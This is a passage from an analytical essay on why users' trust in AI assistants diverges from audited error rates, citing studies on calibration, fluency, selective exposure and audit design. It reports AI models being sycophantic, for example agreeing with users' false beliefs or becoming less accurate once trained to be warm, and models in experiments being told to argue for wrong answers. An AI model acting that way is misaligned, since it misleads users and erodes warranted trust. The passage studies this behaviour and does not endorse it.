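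| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
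| | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between readers' calibration error and the model's the calibration gap. The gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, but that model answered a different kind of question, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models mislead people less.

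Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so hard questions were overrepresented. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiments. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident by 22 percentage points without misreading any of the explanations.

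That criticism does not apply to the discrimination gap (the difference in AUC), because AUC depends only on whether right answers receive more confidence than wrong ones. The gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, typical long explanations had between 64 and 115 words depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The barest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the barest. The average AUC, which measures how well readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the barest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

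Fluency in the strict sense probably can't explain this, since a hundred words take more effort to read than nine. Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy. Length, like polish, would be a reasonable cue with human authors, who can rarely write a long explanation of something they don't understand.

Readers' confidence also depended strongly on how much doubt an explanation expressed. It was lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They reused data from the second experiment instead of showing people new explanations. They kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, then recalculated the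 two measures. Both improved for all three models, as the table shows.

The estimates are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649. Both figures are worse than those in the table but still better than those for ordinary explanations.

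Readers told right answers from wrong ones better when the wording reflected the model's uncertainty, although they knew no more physics than readers in the first experiment. Part of the original failure must therefore have come from the wording rather than from readers' ignorance. But judging the AI better did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. Across these experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time.

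### Chatbots trained to be warmer

The style of an answer can be misleading about its accuracy, not just uninformative. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a chatbot friendlier also makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more warmth, empathy and validation, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies.

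The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 percentage points, or 60.3% relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. These two figures can give very different impressions, because a rise from 5% to 8% is only three percentage points but a relative increase of 60%.

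The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat. The warm models made more errors than the originals, and these additions changed the size of the difference.

| Version of the question | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As written | 7.4 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
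| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The result for false beliefs is a case of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user rather than give an accurate answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, in relative terms, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

The paper's abstract reports an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the averages for questions as written. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which a reader could easily mistake for a relative fall. For an ordinary factual question with nothing personal in it, an increase of 7.43 percentage points is the better summary.

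Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

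The study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that tone can be a misleading guide to accuracy. A user who chose between the warm and cold versions by how kind they sounded would have picked the one that made more errors. Published test scores might not help such a user much either, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The study can't show that warmth causes overtrust, because the researchers did not ask anyone how far they trusted the answers.

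A warmer model need not always be less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024 and acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs. They suggest that the models may have learned the trade-off from people, who often soften the truth to be kind. If so, examples of kind but honest disagreement might teach a model to be both warm and accurate.

### Does better evidence crowd out fluency?

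Even if all these findings are right, good writing may not explain much. The classic experiments used obscure trivia, such as claims about Osorno, so people had almost nothing to judge by except how easy the claims were to read. Someone deciding about cancer treatment can ask a doctor and read papers, and a slight feeling of ease might count for very little against that evidence.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) seemed to answer this objection. It found that repetition raised belief in false statements even among people who knew the correct answer. Some participants who could identify the short pleated skirt worn by Scots as a kilt were still more inclined to accept that it is a sari after seeing that claim repeatedly. The paper called this "knowledge neglect" and concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have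 the relevant knowledge.

Later work partly restores the objection. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compares two accounts of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the first, they search their memory and rely on how easy the statement is to process only if they find nothing. In the second, they search their memory only if the statement doesn't feel easy to process. Seven existing data sets, including those of Fazio and colleagues, did not clearly favour either account once the researchers had corrected a flaw in the memory-first model. Two new experiments with 324 people favoured the memory-first account.

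In the first of these, with 198 participants, repetition raised acceptance of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, of plausible false ones by 0.25, and of obviously implausible false ones by only 0.17. Knowledge therefore weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the second, people judged statements far more accurately after a helpful hint, but the hint did not significantly change the effect of repetition. These experiments used single sentences of trivia, but researchers at Radboud University have tested whether expertise protects readers from errors in well-written explanations.

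On the memory-first account, fluency has a limited effect on experts, but most users of AI often find nothing relevant in memory and so judge an answer by how easily it reads. This also helps explain why novices trust answers they can't check. Ignorance alone doesn't explain that trust, but an answer that reads well, or is long and confidently worded, gives novices what feels like a positive reason to believe it.

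Whether it is rational to trust polished writing depends on whose writing people learned from, and they can relearn how to judge it. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment in which participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false. For one group, every easy-to-read statement was true, such as that a day has 24 hours, and every hard-to-read one was false. For another group, this was reversed. When both groups then judged unfamiliar statements, the first group tended to believe the easy-to-read ones and the second group the hard-to-read ones. The second group's training also affected how they judged repeated statements, which now seemed less likely to be true.

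Users of AI assistants would have to learn something less dramatic, that good writing is weak evidence either way of whether an answer is right. But the participants in that experiment knew which training statements were true. To learn the same kind of lesson, users would have to find out regularly which of an assistant's well-written answers were wrong.

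## The view that users see a selected sample of answers and rarely learn which were wrong

Most users of AI assistants don't regularly find out which answers were wrong. According to the third explanation, this is why they trust assistants more than audits would justify. They might judge an assistant's record quite well if they saw all of it, but they see only an unrepresentative part.

Suppose a woman uses an assistant for her garden but takes her tax questions to an accountant, so she never sees how the assistant handles tax. She asks it "Why is tap water bad for tomatoes?" because she already believes it is, and gets a list of reasons. She checks a planting date only if it seems odd. When the assistant wrongly identifies a harmless mushroom as poisonous, she throws the mushroom away and never learns of the mistake.

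She can therefore miss errors because of which questions she asks, how she phrases them, which answers she checks, and whether the outcome ever becomes known. Researchers call it selective exposure when people see an unrepresentative set of information because of their own choices. The term covers everything in the example except the mushroom, where the problem is missing feedback.

### When a partial view leads to overtrust

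Checking few answers does not by itself make anyone trust an assistant too much. Someone who checked every tenth answer would, over time, find about the right share of errors. What matters is whether wrong answers are less likely to come to light than right ones. Let e be the assistant's error rate, w the chance that the user learns that a wrong answer was wrong, and r the chance that she gets confirmation of a right one. Among the answers whose truth she learns, the share of errors is

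e·w / [e·w + (1 − e)·r].

If a user is equally likely to learn whether an answer was correct when it is wrong as when it is right, the error rate among the answers she learns about will match the overall error rate. But if 20% of all answers are wrong, and she learns the truth about 5% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, errors will make up only about 6% of the answers she learns about. If she instead learns the truth about 20% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, errors will make up 50%, and she will trust the assistant too little.

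Even when w and r are equal, so that the answers she learns the truth about are a representative sample, she can trust the assistant too much if that sample is small. She may count every answer she never checked as correct, a version of the mistake, described earlier, of taking the absence of a noticed error as proof that there is none. If the true error rate is 20% and she learns the truth about a tenth of the answers, she will then estimate it at 2%. Or she may start with too high an opinion of the assistant and learn too little to correct it.

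### What people ask, and in what words

People seem to give assistants the questions they expect them to handle well. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used AI models such as ChatGPT. One respondent used AI to shorten their own texts and discarded any bad results. Another relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions in an unfamiliar field.

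A good opinion formed in this way may be quite accurate for the questions behind it. It becomes overtrust when the person moves to a different kind of question, as Joe Riley did when he went from baseball times to leukaemia. (The choice of questions also affects the auditors' figures, which is a separate explanation of the gap.)

People often word questions in ways that reflect what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports this pattern across 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged 9% to 34% of the terms to be slanted, depending on the topic. The slant tended to match the person's beliefs, but the correlations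 were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had picked their words to confirm what they believed, so most people who search narrowly apparently don't mean to.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned the wording of people's searches to measure its effect on their beliefs. For example, some participants searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the search on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When another 251 people saw identical caffeine results but thought they came from different searches, their beliefs did not differ, so the results rather than the wording must have made the difference.

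ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect in a study with GPT-3.5, an older model. Each of 774 people read an answer to a prompt that leaned one way. People who read answers to opposite prompts differed by about half a standard deviation in their views on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime, although the answers also mentioned the opposing view.

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect in ordinary use, because most of the search terms people wrote themselves did not lean either way. When 751 people looked up caffeine, their earlier beliefs predicted their later ones modestly more strongly if they searched in their own words (a slope of 0.64) than if they used a balanced phrase (0.55).

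Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs about caffeine and crime rather than trust in the tool. They also found that people don't notice what a narrow answer leaves out. They gave 793 people either an ordinary short chatbot answer about age and mental ability or one that they had told ChatGPT to balance. The two groups formed different beliefs but rated the answers as equally useful and relevant. A narrow answer may contain no false statement, so there may be no error for users to notice.

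A conversation may encourage leading questions more than a search box does. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-4 in which 115 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as whether to cancel student debt. They used either a conventional search engine, a chatbot that drew on the same documents, or a version of the chatbot that cited its sources. The share of a person's queries that supported their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by an average of 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot, and 16 with the version that cited its sources.

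Since people made only three or four queries each, a 15-point difference is about one extra confirming query for every two people. This difference didn't change their attitudes or the balance of the essays they wrote afterwards, perhaps because the chatbot gave balanced answers to unbalanced questions. But the chatbot's users did more strongly favour a new article that supported their side over one that opposed it. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot biased toward the user's view made the questions even more one-sided.

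### Sycophancy as a filter

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Truth Is Overridden* that when a user stated a wrong answer as an opinion, AI models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% depending on the model, and hardly changed with whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

Errors of this kind are especially hard to notice because the answer matches what the reader already believes. They also change what she learns from checking. Suppose an assistant gives her 100 answers, 20 of them wrong (the numbers here are invented). Of the 80 right answers, 50 agree with what she already thought and 30 contradict it. She checks 30% of the answers that contradict her and 5% of those that agree.

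If 16 of the 20 errors agree with her, as they might with a sycophantic assistant, about 15% of the answers she checks will be wrong. If only 8 agree with her, about 26% will be. The assistant's error rate is 20% in both cases. Checking what seems wrong would normally make an assistant look worse than it is, but sycophancy can reverse this because fewer of the errors seem wrong to her.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths (2026), shows that agreement can mislead people even without false statements. The experiment used a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another set of numbers. The researchers varied how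 the model chose these sets.

| How GPT-5.1 chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the model had much the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has some reason to become more confident, because even numbers picked at random would rarely fit that pattern. But she wrongly assumes that the model picks at random, when it is picking numbers to fit her guess.

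Batista and Griffiths prove that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who does not know how the model chooses. Let p(h | d₀) be the probability that people give to a hypothesis h after seeing the first piece of evidence, d₀. Each person proposes a hypothesis h\*, drawn from these probabilities, and the assistant returns an example d₁ that it draws from p(d | h\*) instead of from the truth. Averaged over people and examples,

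E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Each person therefore grows more certain, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. Suppose the initial evidence favours rule A over rule B by 60% to 40%. About 60% of people will propose A and 40% will propose B. After seeing enough examples that agree with their own rule, both groups will be almost sure of it without having learned anything about which rule is right.

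The puzzle was abstract, and participants had no stake in the answer. In the random condition, 16.1% of participants did not give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guesses, and this gap makes the comparison less reliable. Batista and Griffiths also measured people's confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the model. Still, a user who leaves a conversation more confident in a wrong belief has no reason to think the assistant made an error.

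### Do people trust an assistant that agrees with them?

If users recognised sycophancy and trusted the assistant less because of it, the filter would do less harm. Experiments on whether they do have had conflicting results. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Participants had to consult the model on the first question and could choose whether to do so on the other two. In the standard group, 94% used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% in the sycophantic group.

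Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half who saw the answers, which suggests that people need feedback to lose trust in a sycophantic assistant. However, the groups were small, and many of those who saw no answers were also suspicious. Of the 16 of them who followed the model on all three questions, 15 called it unreliable or inaccurate, mostly because it kept agreeing with them.

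The model agreed with everything, so following it meant keeping one's own answer, and the 58% may include people who weren't relying on it at all. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some because they had not followed the instructions and others because the model had not been sycophantic.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who received approval rated the model's competence and reliability 8% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. Both groups described the model with words such as "objective" and "fair" about equally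 often.

Quarrels have no established correct answers. A model instructed to condemn the user is also not a neutral comparison, since some of the difference may only show that people dislike being criticized. But Cheng and colleagues studied conversations in which users can easily mistake agreement for good judgment, whereas Carro's participants asked for a fact and got their own guess back.

Much of the conflict may be explained by how obvious the agreement is. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a model complimented the user and whether it shifted its position toward the user's. Shifting position reduced trust in a complimentary model but increased trust in one with a neutral tone. Users may therefore discount flattery they recognise and miss subtler agreement, which is more likely to make a wrong answer look like an independent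 opinion.

Flattery may also make a model more persuasive when it disagrees with a user. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, when the AI argued against a person's initial answer, the odds that the person would adopt the AI's answer were about two and a half times as high if its opening message contained flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this does not prove that it caused people to change their answers.

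### Which answers people check

Many people decide whether to check an answer based on their impression of it. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another followed "my gut instinct". About two-thirds of the users said they had come across a hallucination, meaning a false but plausible statement by an AI model. More than half of those users had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. One wrote that such answers "contradicted common sense".

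People therefore mostly remember the obvious errors. They don't remember the plausible ones and can't tell how many there were. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, which was probably the more accurate answer for many of those who said they hadn't.

People who notice errors often trust AI as much as they did before. Ryser and colleagues asked participants how hallucinations had affected their trust in AI models, and 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. They interpret this as sensible adjustment, because many participants distinguished between uses. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put the figure at 70–80% when the information had to be correct.

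Another participant still put their trust at 90–95% because "I usually get very good answers". Whether that is a good reason depends on how the participant judged the answers. If they counted answers as correct without checking them, unnoticed errors may partly explain their high trust.

The survey did not compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of the answers they had received, so we can't tell from it whether people adjusted by the right amount. Participants volunteered through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and described their own behaviour at one point in time. Some said they verified everything but also said they relied on AI summaries without checking them.

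### What people learn from outcomes

Mistakes often don't have the prompt and obvious consequences that would alert even a user who never checks answers. Jones and colleagues list several reasons for this. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the assistant's advice on it. Some questions, such as those about history or personal relationships, may never get a decisive answer.

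Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving people feedback in some conditions and withholding it in others. All four of their experiments used the design described earlier, in which four conversations established the adviser's track record and the adviser disagreed with the person in a fifth. In the first experiment, people received feedback after each conversation. The second repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers.

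The third experiment randomly assigned which of 420 students saw the correct answers. For the last question, the researchers chose the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), which made it much harder for the AI to persuade them. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The fourth experiment compared how GPT-5 and human advisers influenced the decisions of 263 people, all of whom got feedback. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer on the last question.

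| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human advisers | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on an AI that had been right than on one that had been wrong, but without feedback the AI's record made no significant difference to their reliance. The always-wrong AI's small lead in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

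Students in the second experiment had noticed some signs that the AI was unreliable. When they disagreed with it during the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated how often the AI was mistaken on a seven-point scale, giving the always-wrong AI 4.0 and the always-right AI 3.0. Yet they were just as likely to follow the always-wrong AI as the always-right one on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. They may have needed someone else to confirm their suspicions first.

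Feedback corrected people's general trust, but they could still be misled by a particular wrong answer. The 67% in the third experiment gave up a correct answer they were very confident in because an AI that had been right four times argued for a wrong one. It was reasonable to rely on the AI's record, but they couldn't tell from it which answer would be wrong.

Trust in AI also started high, without any record to support it. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the AI only once it had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with GPT-5 on the very first question adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Four correct answers raised the figure for GPT-5 only to 90%, which was not a significant increase. Two errors in four brought it down to 55%. (One exploratory comparison, which allowed for GPT-5 arguing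 for the truth more often at the start, did find a rise, from 74% to 90%.)

This supports the simplest version of the view, in which people start with a high opinion of an assistant and nothing lowers it. People followed human advisers less often overall. A good record didn't significantly help these advisers, perhaps because many explained even correct answers badly. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

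The experiment was artificial. The questions were hard, with two options each and an average score of 47% in a trial run, which is no better than guessing. Conversations lasted at most five minutes and typically had about six messages, and nobody earned more for being right. The researchers had told the models to persuade people of an assigned answer, true or false, whereas ordinary assistants have no such instructions. Feedback was either immediate and authoritative or absent, but in ordinary life it is often partial or late.

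These features don't all affect the results in the same direction. People with money or their health at stake might look harder for signs of unreliability. But an assistant that is wrong four times in a row is much easier to recognize as unreliable than one that is wrong once in twenty answers. A user of the better assistant might need months of feedback to learn what the students learned in four conversations, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

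### When errors are easier to see than successes

Selection can also make people trust an assistant too little. Users notice when a program it wrote crashes, but have no reason to think about who wrote a program that runs. Newspapers report that a lawyer cited invented cases, but not that thousands of others cited real ones. People may also remember one absurd answer better than a hundred useful ones. In the formula above, w is then greater than r, so errors make up a larger share of the answers people see or remember than of the answers the assistant produces.

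Direct evidence that this causes undertrust is scarce. The closest case arose by accident in a survey by Ryser and colleagues, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. "Damn, now I have even less trust," wrote one, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and was now thinking of giving it up. Another said the example cast doubt on every answer AI had ever given. One vivid failure can evidently outweigh a long run of answers that seemed fine. But neither participant had known about hallucinations before, so their earlier trust may have been too high, and the example may have brought it closer to what the AI's actual reliability warranted.

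For most kinds of answer, nobody has measured whether users are more likely to find out when an answer is wrong or when it is right. This probably varies by use. A programmer who runs every piece of code will discover many of the errors, while someone who reads summaries of research papers will discover few, and fewer still if the assistant is sycophantic.

Undertrust may also last longer than overtrust, because people who give up on an assistant stop seeing its answers. Five participants in the survey had never used AI models, and one said this was because they distrusted the quality. Others had cut down their use after learning about hallucinations, including one who went back to "normal 'googling'". If the assistants improve, these people will be slow to find out. Surveys of regular users will also leave them out, and so will show more trust than surveys of everyone who has tried an assistant.

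## The view that audits and everyday impressions measure different things

Suppose a man in Leeds asks an AI assistant what a prescription costs, and it gives the charge in England but says it applies across the UK. He now knows what he will pay, so he has no complaint. A fact-checker would mark the answer down, because prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Neither of them is misjudging the answer, since he is considering only the charge he will pay and the fact-checker is considering the whole claim.

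The example is invented, but Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, describes real answers like it in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It found that several AI models presented rules from one part of the country as if they applied everywhere.

In most of the other explanations, users think too highly of AI assistants, but in the fourth, a satisfied user and an auditor can both be right because they judge different answers. The user has seen hundreds of answers to her own questions, from the version of the assistant she uses, and she knows what she needed from them. Auditors have often tested an older version with a few dozen questions of their own and marked the answers against a standard meant for all users.

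Her impression may then predict the error rate on her own questions better than the audit does, even if she misses most errors. In the simple model of noticed errors, the auditors reported an error rate of 24.4%, the true rate on the user's own questions was 4.8%, and she noticed errors in 1.2% of answers. Her estimate was off by 3.6 percentage points, but she would have been off by almost 20 if she had used the auditors' figure.

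### Questions designed to be hard

The BMJ Open audit of chatbots' health answers is an example of a result that depends on the questions asked. CIDRAP reports that the researchers rated 49.6% of 250 answers as problematic, 30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly". According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they chose five fields in which misinformation was already common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also worded the questions to "strain" the chatbots toward misinformation or bad advice. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

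Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. If the researchers asked equal numbers of each, about 59% of the answers to open questions and 40% of the answers to closed ones were problematic. The chatbots did best on questions about vaccines and cancer and worst on questions about nutrition and athletic performance.

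Leung and Urminsky found that people's own search terms sometimes lean one way, so leading questions also occur outside audits. An audit meant to represent everyday use should therefore include some slanted questions, but not consist entirely of questions designed to provoke errors.

Questions built around false stories do not always produce bad answers. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test for which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did.

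Two days before that article appeared, Full Fact (2026) published an analysis with a gloomier headline. Several models had given its staff misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after Full Fact had published articles about them. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Both articles can be right, though they may seem to conflict, because a chatbot can debunk most of the propaganda put to it and still repeat several fresh rumours. The words "mostly" and "several" don't specify an error rate.

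A larger audit, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found in 2025 that 45% of AI answers about the news had at least one significant issue. The figure for health answers is similar, but the similarity means little because the audits counted different things. A significant issue in a news answer can be a poor source for a true statement, while a health answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

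For its benchmark, Full Fact asked leading AI models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and one stopped giving a coherent answer it had previously given.

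Asking a model the same questions every day shows how often its answers change, which neither a one-off audit nor an ordinary user would discover. If a model gets a question wrong on one day in five, an auditor who asks once has a 20% chance of recording an error, and a user who asks once can't tell that the answer would be different on another day. Ten weeks of daily answers come to 1,540 per model, but they cover only 22 questions, so they are better evidence of the model's accuracy on those subjects than of its accuracy in general.

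### Different versions of the same assistant

The BMJ Open researchers questioned their chatbots in February 2025, but the results came out in April 2026, and anyone who read them and then opened ChatGPT would have used a newer model. OpenAI's own measurements suggest how much difference that can make. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's August 2025 report on how it tested the model before release, includes a test that used questions from ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on.

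| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

GPT-5 consisted of a fast model (gpt-5-main) and a slower one (gpt-5-thinking) for harder problems. The slower model had an error rate of 4.8%, much lower than the 22.0% of o3, an earlier reasoning model. But most of the answers ChatGPT users received came from the fast model, whose error rate was 11.6%. A newspaper could have reported either 4.8% or 11.6% as "GPT-5's error rate".

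Even a full product name may not identify what someone is using. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool, under the same names. The difference in accuracy between two models can also depend on their settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models answer quickly with little reasoning.

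Web search should help with facts that change, such as the outdated policies and figures that Full Fact found. The BMJ Open researchers describe chatbots that do not look up current information by default, so their results may not apply to an assistant that does. But search does not guarantee accuracy. In the test Huo describes, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. To find out how much search helps, an auditor would have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off.

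### Wrong claims and wrong answers

In OpenAI's figures, whether o3 or GPT-4o ranks as more accurate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. o3 got a slightly smaller share of its claims wrong (12.7% compared with 12.9%), but a larger share of its answers contained a major error. One possible reason is that o3 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to make one.

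Counting only major errors has an even bigger effect. If 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong and its average answer had 7.7 correct claims, the average answer also had about 1.1 wrong ones. Yet only 22% of its answers contained a major error. gpt-5-thinking averaged about one wrong claim per three answers. If those errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would have contained at least one, six times the 4.8% that contained a major one. The 29% would be lower if errors clustered in the same answers, but an auditor who counted every error could still have reported a much higher rate from the same answers.

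Users presumably have their own threshold for what counts as an error. Someone who asks how to get to a museum will not mind if the assistant gets the museum's founding year wrong, and may not consider the answer wrong. If she says the assistant is right 95% of the time, she may mean that 95% of its answers served her purpose, in which case an auditor who counts the wrong year as an error does not contradict her.

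A company can get quite different results when it tests the same model twice. The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI measured GPT-5 Thinking again when it tested GPT-5.2. In the new test, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, down from 4.5%, but 7.3% of its answers contained a major error, up from 4.8%. A general improvement or decline in the model would not easily explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions. OpenAI may have changed the mix of questions or divided the answers into smaller claims. In either case, someone who compared only the answer error rates could easily conclude that the model had got worse.

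### What counts against an answer that leaves something out

An answer can contain only true statements and still omit the fact the reader needed. The BMJ Open researchers therefore scored completeness as well as accuracy, and looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Users will rarely notice an omission, but they may be right not to care about it.

A model's score on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, depends heavily on which omissions count against it. Graders compare each answer with a list of criteria it should meet. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. Neither score is an error rate, since an answer can lose points for leaving out a detail even if everything it says is true.

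Short answers are at a particular disadvantage. On the standard version of HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower, even after an adjustment that favours shorter answers. OpenAI attributes the decline to its answers covering fewer of the listed details. On HealthBench Consensus, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.7 points higher than its predecessor. A patient might well prefer the shorter answer, which would be worse only if she needed the missing details.

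### Answers and refusals to answer

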